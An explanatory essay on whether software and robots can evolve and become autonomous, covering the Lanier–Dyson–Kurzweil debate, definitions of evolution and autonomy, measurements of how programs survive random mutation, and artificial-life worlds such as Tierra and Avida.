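# Can machines become autonomous through evolution, or are they always systems of people and computers?

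## The two claims and what they mean by evolution and autonomy

Machine evolution is the idea that programs and robots could change over generations as living things do, by copying, variation and selection, with nobody designing the outcome. The novelist Samuel Butler explored the idea in the 1860s, before electronic computers existed. Engineers have used a limited form of it for decades, in which a computer produces many variants of a program, scores them and builds the next batch from the best. The disputed claim is that software could one day evolve without anyone running the process, adapt to whatever conditions it meets, and eventually do without people altogether. Those who reject this claim answer that software breaks when anyone changes it blindly. They also argue that an "autonomous" machine is really a machine together with the people who build, patch and restart it, and that these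 people do the adapting credited to the machine.

George Dyson, a historian of technology, defended the evolutionary claim in *Darwin Among the Machines*, which takes its title from Butler. According to Salon's summary in *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?* (1997), Dyson suggested that a new kind of intelligence might one day emerge, undirected and unplanned, as fragments of software replicate across the internet. Three years later he argued against Jaron Lanier's *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) on Edge, a website where scientists and technologists publish essays and reply to one another. Lanier, a computer scientist and musician who helped pioneer virtual reality, was attacking his own profession.

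### Lanier's argument

Lanier criticized a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism", which he said many of his friends and colleagues held in some version. The most dramatic was that computers would soon design their own successors, each generation arriving faster than the last, and would overwhelm humanity, maybe around 2020. Lanier objected that someone would have to write the software to start this process, and nobody had shown any sign of being able to. The believers answered that the software could evolve through a Darwinian process if programmers could not write it.

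He replied that people had already tried. More than a decade of work on Darwinian programming, which he enjoyed taking part in, had produced what he called "fascinating and impressive isolated results" but had not made software in general any better. He was describing the field in 2000, and later work could overturn his assessment. He also had a more theoretical doubt, because evolution seemed to him brilliant at optimizing but stupid at strategizing. It made superb feet, fins and claws but never the wheel. A process that keeps only small improvements can get stuck on a design that no small change improves, even when a very different design would be much better.

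The argument centres on brittleness, the tendency of software to fail outright when a small part of it changes. Software, Lanier wrote, "breaks before it bends". He told MetroActive in an interview, "If every little thing isn't perfect, it breaks." The manifesto only loosely links brittleness to evolution. Lanier made the link more precise six years later in *The Gory Antigora* (2006), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. He argued that a small change in DNA usually has little or no effect on the organism. Everyone's genes differ, yet few people have serious birth defects. A slightly different animal therefore does slightly better or worse, and selection can act on the difference. When a small change to a program makes it crash, the crash doesn't indicate which change would have been an improvement.

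Eric Raymond, a programmer known for writing about open-source software, thought Lanier had the biology wrong. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier* (2006), he pointed to fruit flies, in which a mutation at a single point in certain genes that control body layout has drastic effects. He argued that biology only looks robust because most victims of bad mutations die unseen in the womb. Lanier answered in Cato Unbound's *Kicking Off the Conversation* (2006) that the number of dead embryos doesn't matter, as long as enough of the other mutations are survivable and similar enough to one another to give adaptation a signal through the noise. Lanier's argument seems stronger, but it turns a sweeping statement about the nature of software into a question of how often a small change to a program has a small effect. Anyone can measure that by altering programs at random and counting how many still work,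 but neither man provided such a count.

Lanier's colleagues hoped that a part of a computer system that could change quickly would eventually remake the rest. A neural network running on Linux, for example, might grow until it had a flash of insight and rewrote its own operating system. Lanier replied that both software and living things build up in layers that change at different speeds. In a computer, applications sit on top of a slower-changing operating system, and he suggested that the divide between nature and nurture in the human mind might work the same way. In every case he knew of, "a layer that can change fast also can't change very much." Germs adapt quickly to a new drug but would still need a very long time to become owls. Programmers in 2000 could quickly write a new applet, a small program that ran inside a web page, but it looked much like every other applet. Lanier suggested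 that this pattern might reflect an inherent trade-off, but he did not claim to have derived it.

Faster hardware would not help either. Moore's law, the trend of computing power for a given price doubling every year and a half or so, did nothing to improve the quality of software. Lanier gave the example of a program that indexed the files on his laptop, which had taken about an hour ten years earlier but now had to run overnight on a far faster machine. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks, and for many computing problems, doubling the amount of data more than doubles the work. Old code also accumulated in every large system, and each new piece clashed with it in small ways that somebody had to sort out.

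Together, these points led Lanier to forecast a "planet of helpdesks". If hardware keeps improving for another twenty or thirty years while software stays mediocre, the amount of computation will grow so much that maintaining it will occupy almost everyone alive. He joked that this would achieve the socialist dream of full employment by capitalist means. By 2006 he had turned the forecast into a claim about what software is. A program exists only as long as its surroundings match it perfectly, and they match only because large numbers of people, most of them unpaid users, keep adjusting things. His evidence was that NASA could not read much of its own digital data. The argument depends on whether engineers can remove this brittleness. Lanier wrote in the same essay that if someone did, the runaway scenarios he was mocking would become possible, or even normal.

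Lanier ended the manifesto with a popular fear at the time, that microscopic robots would overrun the planet. He wrote that the robots would either run old software, evolve at the speed of bacteria and do little for millions of years, or do new things soon and depend on people. In every case, he argued, people would be in control. This conclusion is the weakest step in the essay. Bacteria that become resistant to an antibiotic within a few years are still bacteria, but they kill patients, and Lanier had cited resistance as an example of evolution's "thrilling speed". Dependence also doesn't amount to control, since a power company doesn't run the hospitals that depend on it.

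### The replies

Dyson agreed with Lanier that the world runs on bad software, but he praised it. He wrote that "it is lousy code that is bringing the digital universe to life," and that perfect code would have left everyone stuck in a programmed, deterministic, lifeless world. He saw crashing copies of Windows and fossil operating systems as the primordial soup from which digital life was emerging. Willard McCarty, who ran an email discussion group for humanities scholars, reproduced most of Dyson's reply in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices* (2000).

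He cited in support a 1956 paper by John von Neumann, the mathematician whose design most computers still follow, on building reliable systems out of unreliable components. Programmers in von Neumann's day could debug their programs but could not trust the hardware from one moment to the next, the opposite of the trouble with Lanier's laptop. The remedy is redundancy, such as having three copies of a component do the same job and taking the majority answer. If each copy errs with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies err, which has probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If each copy fails one time in a hundred, the majority is wrong about three times in ten thousand. The part that counts the votes can fail too, so von Neumann replaced single wires with bundles and restored the majority at each stage of the computation. He showed that this keeps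 errors from accumulating, provided the components' error rate stays below a threshold.

Dyson concluded that it makes no difference whether good code runs on lousy hardware or lousy code on good hardware. The paper does not support that, because its arithmetic depends on errors being independent. Three vacuum tubes rarely fail at the same instant, but three copies of a program with a bug all fail on the same input, so voting among them can't correct the error. Getting independent errors requires different versions of the program, which a person or some other source of variation must produce.

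Dyson had a better argument that does not depend on von Neumann. He thought bad code was driving a push towards the fault-tolerant methods of molecular biology, particularly "template-based addressing". A conventional program fetches data from an exact numbered location, and if the number is off by one it gets the wrong data. Molecules in a cell find each other by fit, and a near fit is often enough. Software that worked this way would survive many changes that break software today. Lanier later came to want something very similar. In his *Discover* column, *Jaron's World*, he proposed a "phenotropic" approach, in which parts of a program would no longer depend on perfect protocols to connect them, and recommended it as closer to biological evolution. The two men therefore disagreed less than it seemed about what software would need in order to evolve. Dyson believed crashes were already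 driving the change. Lanier would presumably have objected that this depended on people reading the crash reports.

Excerpts from Dyson's *Turing's Cathedral* (2012) give another reason to doubt that people plan the digital world as fully as they suppose. Alan Turing proved that no systematic method can determine what a code will do just by examining it. In general, somebody has to run the code to find out. To that extent, programming involves trial and error even when nobody deliberately uses evolutionary methods.

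Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked for decades on pattern recognition and whose forecasts Lanier had singled out, replied in *One Half of an Argument* (2001) that complex software need not be brittle. Programs already handled a growing share of aircraft landings and monitored patients in intensive care, he said, and he knew of no crash that landing software had caused. He also argued that software was improving. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech recognizer with a vocabulary of 1,000 words that needed three hours of training, and in 2001, $50 bought one with 100,000 words that needed five minutes. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. He thus showed progress in software but conceded much of the gap between software and hardware that Lanier was complaining about.

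The landing software answers only half of Lanier's objection, which was that it is essentially impossible to get computers to do complex tasks "in a reliable but modifiable way". Kurzweil quoted the phrase but argued only for reliability. Software can land aircraft safely for years because engineers test it exhaustively and change it very cautiously, and they would not mutate it at random to see whether it improved.

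Kurzweil also answered the question of modifiability with what he called self-organizing methods: neural networks, statistical models and genetic algorithms (programs that vary and select candidate solutions). With these methods, a designer sets up a process and lets the details form themselves, which adds complexity without the brittleness of hand-written rules. His model was the brain. He estimated that the human genome holds 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, yet it gives rise to an organ with 100 trillion connections. This is possible because the genome specifies processes that start randomly and organize themselves through contact with the world.

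Kurzweil did not, however, expect evolution inside a computer to produce intelligence unaided. He agreed with Lanier that setting up a huge genetic algorithm and waiting for human-level intelligence would fail because the search would get stuck. His own plan was to scan the brain, work out its methods and copy them into software by about 2030. So although Lanier had picked him out as a leading believer, the two agreed on the narrow claim about blind variation and selection. Kurzweil still called the whole course of events evolution in a much broader sense, in which life produced humans, humans produced technology, and each stage ran faster than the one before. Lanier had already objected to that picture in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000). He wrote that history is full of exponential trends that stop, and that dinosaurs who extrapolated their own growth would have expected descendants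 as big as the universe.

Other replies dealt less with software. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom McCarty also quotes, asked whether Lanier thought the totalists' dream was impossible or dangerous. He suggested that the most coherent reading combined the two, with the totalists being wrong and taking them seriously producing something else, and something evil. In the same reply he told Lanier to "grow up and do some real criticism", a line that Du Pasquier (2002) passed on to a mailing list. According to Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks called Lanier "a closet Searlean", after John Searle, the philosopher who argued that running a program is never enough to produce understanding. The label may fit what Lanier says about consciousness, but it does not apply to brittleness, which would be just as much of an obstacle if machines were conscious.

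### What evolution requires

Part of the trouble is that Lanier, Dyson and Kurzweil did not mean the same thing by evolution. Biologists have a usable definition. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, traces perhaps the most commonly cited version to the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970):

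- Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
- Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
- Fitness is heritable, so that parents who leave more offspring tend to have offspring who also leave more.

While all three conditions hold, the population will evolve. Lewontin stressed that this requires neither genes nor scarcity. Inheritance requires only some correlation between parent and offspring, which culture could supply. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are already undergoing selection if one divides faster than the other. Any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve.

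Populations of programs easily meet the full definition of evolution by natural selection. Suppose a thousand copies of a small program are spread over many computers, and some have an altered line that makes users more likely to pass them on. Copies made from these inherit the altered line, so after a while most copies in circulation have it.

Brittle software can still evolve. If almost every change breaks a program, selection removes the broken ones and the population stays roughly the same. Lanier's smoothness is an extra condition, needed for evolution to build anything complicated through successive small improvements. He can therefore grant that software evolves in Lewontin's sense and still deny that it will become complicated by evolving.

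A thing can also evolve without being independent. Lewontin describes experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues, who put a single molecule of RNA into a mixture of its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying mistakes produced mutants, some of which multiplied faster than the original. In the presence of a drug that hinders copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1; without the drug, both doubled every minute. This was real natural selection, and very strong. But the experimenters supplied the enzyme, the building blocks and the test tube, without which the molecules would not have been copied. So evolution alone would not make a population of programs independent of the people who provide its computers.

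Kurzweil's idea of evolution is harder to fit to the definition. He describes a series of ever faster stages, from cells to the World Wide Web, which contains no population of copies competing with one another. Evidence for or against such a series concerns the pace of technology.

### Three senses of autonomy

Autonomy is just as slippery, and three things that go by the name need keeping apart.

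*Operational autonomy* means acting during a task without human intervention. A robot vacuum cleaner that cleans while its owner is at work has it. Brooks describes another example in *Beyond Computation*, a robot that goes down oil wells and has to act alone because no radio signal can reach it.

*Adaptive autonomy* means changing oneself, without human help, so as to keep working when the surroundings change. A houseplant in a dim corner, for example, grows towards the window. The vacuum cleaner can't adapt like this. If its owner lays a carpet that its wheels and sensors can't handle, someone has to update or replace it.

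*Self-sufficiency* means keeping one's software, hardware and energy supply going indefinitely without people. The houseplant is not self-sufficient, since it dies when nobody waters it, while the dandelions outside come back every year whatever anyone does.

In much of the argument on Edge, people use one of these senses to answer a point about another. Kurzweil's landing software is a good example of operational autonomy. Lanier's point about helpdesks concerns adaptive autonomy and self-sufficiency, because helpdesks involve people repairing and adjusting software after the world around it has changed. Safe landings, however many, don't count against his point. Nor does the existence of helpdesks show that a machine cannot complete a long and difficult task alone. Any adaptive autonomy in Dyson's living digital universe belongs to the whole population, since an individual copy of Windows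 does not adapt when it crashes.

Lanier also used "autonomy" in a way that fits none of the three. "There is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility," he wrote. This claim is about who should be held responsible for what machines do, a subject the computer ethicists Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio later examined in detail. One can accept it and still think that machines will adapt without help, just as a dog's owner is responsible for the dog even though it acts on its own. Lanier has kept the underlying view. Walters (2025), in *Jaron Lanier's "Oy, AI"*, reports that he still refuses to join those who idolize generative AI, and the advice in the post's title is not to hide the people.

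Needing other people can't be enough to disqualify a machine from being autonomous, because it would also disqualify nearly everyone who lives in a city. A surgeon who could not grow food or generate electricity for a week is still autonomous in any sense that matters in an operating theatre. Lanier's claim that people are always part of the system is therefore interesting only if it means that people supply the adaptation itself, and not only the electricity.

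Windows in 2000, whose crashes Lanier joked about and Dyson praised, arguably met Lewontin's conditions for evolution, with people doing the work at every stage. Programmers at Microsoft wrote the new versions, Microsoft and the computer makers copied them, customers and corporate buyers decided which ones spread, and technicians and users kept them running. To judge whether a system evolves or runs by itself, we need evidence of who or what makes the variants, copies them, selects among them and keeps them running. Machines might take over one of these jobs while people still do the rest.

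## What random changes do to ordinary programs

If Lanier is right that software "breaks before it bends", a random change should usually ruin a program. Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student who spent the summer of 1957 at an IBM laboratory, was the first person to seriously try changing programs at random. He wanted a machine to find a method for a task without a person working one out first.

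Friedberg used an IBM 704 to simulate a tiny computer he called Herman, which ran a program of 64 instructions. A routine called the Teacher gave Herman an input and checked the answer, and another called the Learner altered the program. For each of the 64 positions, the Learner kept two candidate instructions, and it raised an instruction's score whenever the whole program succeeded with that instruction in place. It favoured the candidate with the better score and occasionally replaced a poor one with a new instruction picked at random. The Learner had no information about what any instruction did.

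Herman did learn, but it made several hundred thousand errors before it managed one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could think of. In The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* (1958), Friedberg said he was about as close to his goal as "the first man who discovered that paper sticks to a comb" was to radio.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1961 that the machine had taken about a thousand times longer than it would have taken to write complete programs at random and try each one. Changing a single instruction in a program that doesn't work usually gives another program that doesn't work, so the scores carried little information and the Learner kept trying similar programs that also failed.

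Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) reported in *A Learning Machine* that machines that scored individual instructions could do better than machines that didn't, and that it helped to split a problem into parts and take them in order of difficulty. Splitting helps because it reduces the number of tries needed. If finding a program by chance takes 300,000 tries for each of two tasks, doing the tasks one after the other takes 600,000 tries, but finding one program that does both at once takes 90 billion. Minsky still judged the improved machine a little worse than chance.

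Friedberg started from random instructions, so he was testing whether blind variation can build a program from nothing. That is harder than changing a working program without breaking it, so his result does not prove that code is brittle, though it is often taken as proof.

### The Wistar symposium

In April 1966, a group of mathematicians and biologists met at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia to debate whether random mutation and natural selection could account for life. Two of the sceptics used computer programs as evidence. Murray Eden, an engineering professor at MIT, argued that no existing formal language could tolerate random changes to its strings of symbols, because they almost always destroy the meaning. Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, a French mathematician who had helped found the theory of formal languages, said that a program altered at random jams, and put the chance of even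 seeing what it would compute at less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Schützenberger's deeper point was that nothing guarantees that texts differing by a few letters will produce animals that are built and behave alike. Forty years later, Lanier made the same kind of argument about software. He assumed that small changes to DNA produce similar animals, but denied that small changes to software produce programs that behave similarly.

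Some of the biologists replied with little more than impatience. The embryologist C. H. Waddington accused Schützenberger of arguing for special creation, which Schützenberger denied. Ernst Mayr, responding to another speaker's calculations, took comfort from the fact that evolution had occurred, so the figures would somehow have to be consistent with it. That is a fair defence of biology, but it doesn't help anyone who wants software to evolve. If organisms evolved but programs jam when changed at random, DNA must differ from program text in some way that matters.

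Sewall Wright, a founder of population genetics, compared selection to the game of twenty questions, in which twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one object from about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Selection can likewise find a solution in steps, but it needs informative answers. A player who hears "the program crashed" after every question learns almost nothing, so selection's success depends heavily on how often random changes crash the program.

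### Counting the survivors

In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) measured how often programs still pass their tests after a random change. They took 22 working programs, made up of fourteen pieces of production software (such as the search tool grep), four benchmarks with thousands of tests each, and four short sorting programs. Each mutation copied, deleted or swapped a randomly chosen statement, or a single instruction in the compiled assembly code, and they mutated only code that the tests ran. They called a mutation neutral if the program still passed all its tests, and defined a program's mutational robustness as the fraction of its mutants that were neutral. The average was 36.8%, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

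Poor tests can let broken programs through. The pass rate averaged 26.7% for the sorting programs, whose tests covered every instruction, 29.8% for the benchmarks, and 43.7% for the production software, whose tests reached only 38% of the statements. Weak testing therefore probably inflates the production figure, but it can't explain the others so easily. The researchers checked 35 neutral variants of one sorting program by hand, and all of them still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, and ten had changed internal values that never affected the result.

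*A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) repeated the study in another language, Java, and reached the same conclusion. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues estimated that about 30% of random changes to source code are harmless, and wrote that nobody yet knows why software is this robust.

Lanier and Raymond didn't have these counts when they argued over whether genes are as fragile as code. Schulte and colleagues cite estimates that about 16% of mutations in fruit flies and 30% in hominids are effectively neutral, excluding those equivalent to the original, and that yeast tolerates the loss of almost 40% of its genes. They warn that the comparison is hard to interpret because many things affect robustness in living organisms, including how stable the environment is and how central a gene is. Still, the numbers give Raymond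 some support, since software doesn't look uniquely fragile.

Raymond also argued in Cato Unbound that DNA and digital media both rely on error-correcting codes, which can fail in either. This argument supports his case less, because error correction protects a program while a computer copies it and so removes the accidental variation that evolution would need. It also doesn't soften the effect of a change once the altered program is running.

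### One change at a time

To illustrate Wright's point about small steps, suppose 30% of changes are neutral and each acts independently of the others. Someone who makes ten changes and tests only at the end has a 0.3¹⁰ chance of getting a working program, or about 1 in 170,000. Someone who tests after every change, and undoes any change that breaks the program, needs an average of 1/0.3 tries per step, or about 33 tries for ten steps.

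Schulte and colleagues repeatedly mutated a short sorting program, keeping a population of a hundred variants and discarding every mutant that failed its tests. After 250 steps they had a hundred programs that still passed, each 250 edits away from the original. The programs had also become more tolerant of further mutations, partly because they had accumulated useless instructions. But tolerance rose a little even when the researchers barred any program longer than the original.

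Real edits are not independent, and programs survive several edits without testing in between more often than they would if each edit carried a separate risk. In *Program transformation landscapes for automated program modification using Gin*, Petke, Alexander and colleagues (2023) generated a million random edit sequences for ten Java programs, the largest with about half a million lines. Between 12% and 34% of the edited programs passed their tests after one statement edit, and 2% to 6% after five. If the edits had been independent, even a 34% pass rate would have fallen to about 0.5% after five (0.34⁵). All five edits went into the same section of code, and some sections probably tolerate far more edits than others. In about a fifth of the successful sequences that the researchers could trace, a later edit also repaired damage from an earlier one, often just by undoing it.

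People still make the Wistar argument. Richard Stevens, a lawyer, made a version of it in Mind Matters' *Why Software Cannot Just Evolve* (2021). Mind Matters is published by the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design as an alternative to Darwinian evolution, and Stevens is a fellow of the institute's Walter Bradley Center. He wrote a short BASIC program that lists the prime numbers from 2 to 101, and used a second program to change one character in it at random. In one run a 5 became a W, and the program stopped with a syntax error. In another an N became a backslash, and the program printed its first prime and crashed. Stevens concluded that undirected mutation always kills software early.

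Two crashes are too few to establish a failure rate, and changing single characters is close to the harshest test available, because most such changes produce text that isn't valid BASIC. Petke and colleagues found that edits to whole lines, which ignore a language's grammar, passed the tests a third as often as edits to statements. Most of the gap came from programs that would not compile. Among those that did, the two kinds of edit passed at about the same rate.

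Some mutations are harmless even in Stevens's own program. Changing the last digit of 101 to a 2 leaves the output the same, because 102 isn't prime. Changing the first digit to a 9 makes the program list every prime up to 901.

Stevens also emphasizes that a crashed program never runs again. The same is true of a dead fruit fly, but evolution needs only some other member of the population to survive and be copied. He concedes that mutations could accumulate in a system built to tolerate failures, but he counts this as evidence of intelligent design. Although people would have to build the system, they wouldn't necessarily have designed whatever evolved inside it.

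### Why surviving is not improving

Many changes are harmless because their effects disappear before they reach the output. William Langdon, a computer scientist at University College London, explains this as a loss of information. Both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 give 8, so an error that turns the first sum into the second can't affect anything later in the program. Multiplying by zero removes any error in the other number. Each operation can remove an error in this way, so an error that is many layers of operations deep seldom reaches the output.

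In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2022) tested ten programs he had evolved to compute the Fibonacci numbers. He replaced intermediate results with random numbers 9.7 million times, and 99.7% of the test outputs stayed the same. Adding 1 instead gave similar results. The effects shrank a hundredfold over every 14 to 23 layers. These programs were unusual, however, because a thousand generations without a size limit had left most of them with tens of thousands of operations for a task that needs only a handful. In the smallest program, which had 771 operations, about 7.5% of the disturbances changed an output.

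The same thing happens in software that people wrote. Langdon (2024), in *Deep Mutations have Little Impact*, mutated an image-processing program written in C, and more than 53% of the mutants compiled and produced identical output. Leaving aside errors that the program itself detected, almost no change more than 30 nested functions deep had any effect outside. Hardware faults often vanish too. *percolation of the impact of coding mistakes through a program* (2023) describes a study in which over 80% of the bits flipped by radiation had no detectable effect on the program. (A flipped bit in memory is not normally passed on to later copies, so this is evidence about fragility and not about evolution.)

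This robustness also has a drawback for evolution. Selection cannot favour a neutral variant over its rivals, because they all score the same. Langdon (2024) argues that evolved programs improve more and more slowly as they get deeper, because fewer changes make a measurable difference. He proposes building systems out of many small, shallow pieces, each close to the environment that tests it.

Neutral changes can help indirectly. Suppose an improvement takes two changes and the first does nothing by itself. Because the first is harmless, it can persist in part of the population until the second occurs. If it were fatal, both would have to happen at once.

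Schulte and colleagues also checked whether neutral variants contain anything useful. They planted five bugs in each of eleven programs and generated 5,000 neutral variants of each program, without using any test that would reveal the bugs. In eight of the programs, at least one variant fixed a planted bug. In total, 207 of the 55,000 variants fixed a bug, or about one in 270, which is a surprisingly high rate for blind changes. But the researchers needed extra tests to identify those 207, and repairing a planted bug restores something programmers had already written, which is much easier than adding a new ability.

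Lanier was asking for changes that make a program slightly better or slightly worse, and the neutral share doesn't count those. A closer measure from the same study is the share of mutants of a sorting program that compiled and ran without crashing, which was 84.8%. About a quarter still sorted correctly. So only around 15% broke in Lanier's sense, and more than half ran to the end and gave a wrong answer.

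Whether such an answer counts as *slightly* wrong depends on the scoring. A pass-or-fail test gives zero to both a blank screen and a list with two items out of order. If the test instead counts misplaced items, nearly sorted lists score better than badly sorted ones, and selection can favor them. Some of the smoothness that Lanier found missing from software can therefore come from the test, which somebody has to write.

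### Conrad's trade-off

Michael Conrad, a computer scientist at Wayne State University in Detroit who studied computing with biological molecules, thought the difficulty was more fundamental than scoring. He argued that no system can be programmable, efficient and good at evolving at the same time.

A machine is programmable, in his sense, if a person can look up in a manual what each instruction does and write down exactly the behaviour they want. This requires each instruction to have the same definite effect regardless of its surroundings. As a result, changing one symbol gives the machine a different but equally exact rule, and nothing in the machine reduces the effect of the change.

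A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape determined by how all of them pull on one another. Unlike changing an instruction in an ordinary program, swapping one amino acid often has only a small effect, particularly if spare amino acids can absorb the strain. Selection can therefore improve proteins gradually, but the same interactions prevent anyone from working out a protein's function by looking up its sequence in a manual.

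An ordinary computer can get around this by simulating a system that tolerates changes better, as Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs, did with its mutation-tolerant instruction set. This is less efficient, because the computer has to execute many exact instructions for each tolerant one. Langdon's Fibonacci programs are inefficient in a similar way, since they withstand almost any disturbance by doing thousands of unnecessary operations. Nehaniv, Hewitt and colleagues, in *What Software Evolution and Biological Evolution Don’t Have in Common*, conclude that evolution fails even on many simple tasks when it varies the bits or characters of standard programs, and does much better with robust encodings.

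The survival rates for ordinary code suggest that Conrad's trade-off is a matter of degree. People wrote grep to be programmable and fast, yet half of the random changes to its source statements left it still passing its tests. His argument is more convincing about improvement, because tolerating changes does not provide the gradual gains that selection needs to build on.

### Should anyone evolve program logic?

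John Regehr, a computer scientist at the University of Utah whose group finds bugs in compilers, raised a more practical objection to a prize-winning 2009 paper on repairing bugs by random mutation. The method reminded him of students who tweak their code more or less at random until it passes the tests. At best they end up with a convoluted program that is full of needless special cases and fails on inputs the tests didn't include.

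Regehr's rule was that people may evolve software as a black box if they can verify its results from outside, but should not evolve logic that programmers will have to understand and maintain. Evolving the valve timings of a car engine is fine, because an engineer can measure the result and nobody needs to know why it works. A compiler fix, however, has to fit in with everything else the compiler does. He promised a public apology and several beers if anyone could get five evolved patches accepted into either of two leading open-source compilers.

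Recent work fits the permissive half of his rule. *The gem5 C glibc Heap Fitness Landscape* (2025) used evolutionary search to tune the memory settings of a million-line program, and easily found savings of 11% without loss of speed. Changing the settings also had far smoother effects than people commonly assume. But these settings are numbers that programmers made adjustable, so the result is weak evidence about changes to a program's logic.

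Part of Regehr's case depends on people maintaining the code. If machines maintained it, it would matter less whether a person could follow the logic, but programs could still pass the tests and fail elsewhere.

### Changes that are not blind

All these survival rates are for random edits. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text and code, can make better-informed edits by rewriting a piece of a program on request. Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model based mutations in genetic improvement*, compared such rewrites with random statement edits in five Java projects. The random edits passed the tests 12% of the time, while those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model when the paper came out, passed 77% of the time. Edits from the smallest model tested passed only 7% of the time, less often than random edits.

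The programs were no less brittle than before. The model had learned from human-written code which changes are likely to work, so the mutations drew on a good deal of human knowledge.

The LLMs also produced fewer distinct edits than random mutation did, which could be a serious drawback. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) studies this problem by having models rewrite programs repeatedly without selection, to see whether new structures keep appearing or the programs converge on a few forms. If they converge, selection will have little variation to act on, even if many variants pass their tests.

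## Programs that evolve in worlds built for them

Schulte and colleagues had to copy the programs they mutated and use tests to decide which copies to keep. Artificial life researchers instead build a simulated computer and fill it with short programs that copy themselves. These digital organisms compete for memory and processor time, and this competition, rather than a test, determines which survive. The researchers also invent the programs' language, so they can look for one that tolerates mutation.

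### Coreworld

One early world was based on Core War, a 1984 game in which players write short programs called warriors and load them into a shared memory, where the last one running wins. The memory doesn't separate code from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponents' instructions or its own. Around 1990 the physicist Steen Rasmussen and his colleagues adapted the game into Coreworld, a kind of chemical soup made of programs. Many programs ran at once, each operation used energy from a local supply, and the team watched for organization to appear.

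Little evolved in the experiments by Rasmussen's team. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) reports that copiers only two instructions long often took over, and that large structures appeared alongside loops from which the programs could not escape. The team also planted a longer copier that worked, but it failed to spread and eventually died out because of errors in its own copying.

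Coreworld had two weaknesses that could explain this. Long copiers were too fragile to survive their own mistakes, and two-instruction copiers had very little to improve. The programs also had no protection from one another. Ray (1991) wrote in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that coherent structures in worlds of this type "demolish one another when they come into contact".

### Tierra

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, designed his own world, Tierra, to avoid both problems, starting with its language. He later wrote in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that a random change to an ordinary program is "almost 100% certain to break the program". Schulte's later counts suggest that Ray exaggerated, although they came from moving whole instructions around, whereas Ray wanted to flip single bits.

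Ray made two changes to standard machine code. First, he cut the number of possible instructions to 32, so that every pattern of five bits is a legal instruction and no mutation can produce an invalid one. The language of Core War has only about ten commands, but each command includes numbers. Counting those, Ray estimated that it has about 10¹¹ possible instructions.

The second change was to have programs refer to places in memory by pattern instead of by number. Dyson recommended the same method to Lanier nine years later. In a Tierran program, a short pattern such as 0001 follows the jump instruction. The simulator searches for the nearest occurrence of the opposite pattern, 1110, and continues from there. If a mutation moves the target a few places, the jump still reaches it.

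Ray then wrote one program, the ancestor, which was 80 instructions long and only copied itself. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, subtracts one location from the other to get its length, and requests a block of memory of that size. It copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and sets the copy running as a separate program. The first copy takes 839 steps. The ancestor soon has about 375 descendants in a memory that holds 60,000 instructions.

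The simulator mutates programs by flipping about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and occasionally flipping others at random. When memory is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs, roughly oldest first, though it removes those that make many errors sooner. Each program can write only inside its own blocks of memory, which stops programs from overwriting each other, but it can read and run its neighbours' code.

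Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. One arose when a single flipped bit, in instruction 42 of the ancestor, changed the pattern marking the start of the copying routine into the pattern marking the end of the program. The mutant measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, leaving out the copying routine. The shortened program can't reproduce alone, but when it searches for the missing routine, it may find a neighbour's and use it to copy itself. Parasites do well because they are short, until their hosts become scarce. Most parasites then find no copying routine within range, the reaper removes them, and the hosts recover.

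According to Lanier, this mutation should have been fatal, since it removed almost half of the program. The program survived only because its neighbours had the missing half.

Ray followed the programs' later evolution over about a billion executed instructions. Programs of 79 instructions appeared that resisted the parasites, and then a 51-instruction parasite that got around the resistance. Certain programs of 80 instructions kept control of a parasite's processor when it ran their copying routine, and made it copy them instead. These programs drove the parasites extinct. They were replaced by 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only beside others like themselves, passing control from one to the next. These finally gave way to 27-instruction cheats that sat between two cooperators and intercepted control as it passed.

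Nobody scored these programs or chose which ones would reproduce, and they meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. Ray did, however, control how processor time was allotted, which strongly affected which programs succeeded. If every program gets the same amount of time, short programs copy themselves faster and selection favours them. If time increases with program length, selection can be neutral or favour long programs. When selection favoured short programs, one run produced a 22-instruction program that copied itself in 146 steps, 5.75 times faster than the ancestor.

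### Avida

Tierran programs became better at copying themselves and at using one another, but they did no other work. The physicist Chris Adami tried to change that with Avida, a world in which programs earn extra processor time by computing something. In 2003 he, the microbiologist Richard Lenski and two colleagues used it to study how a complicated ability evolves (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, *The evolutionary origin of complex features*).

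The ability was a logic function called EQU, which compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. A program needs at least five NANDs to compute EQU, plus other instructions to move the data between them. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

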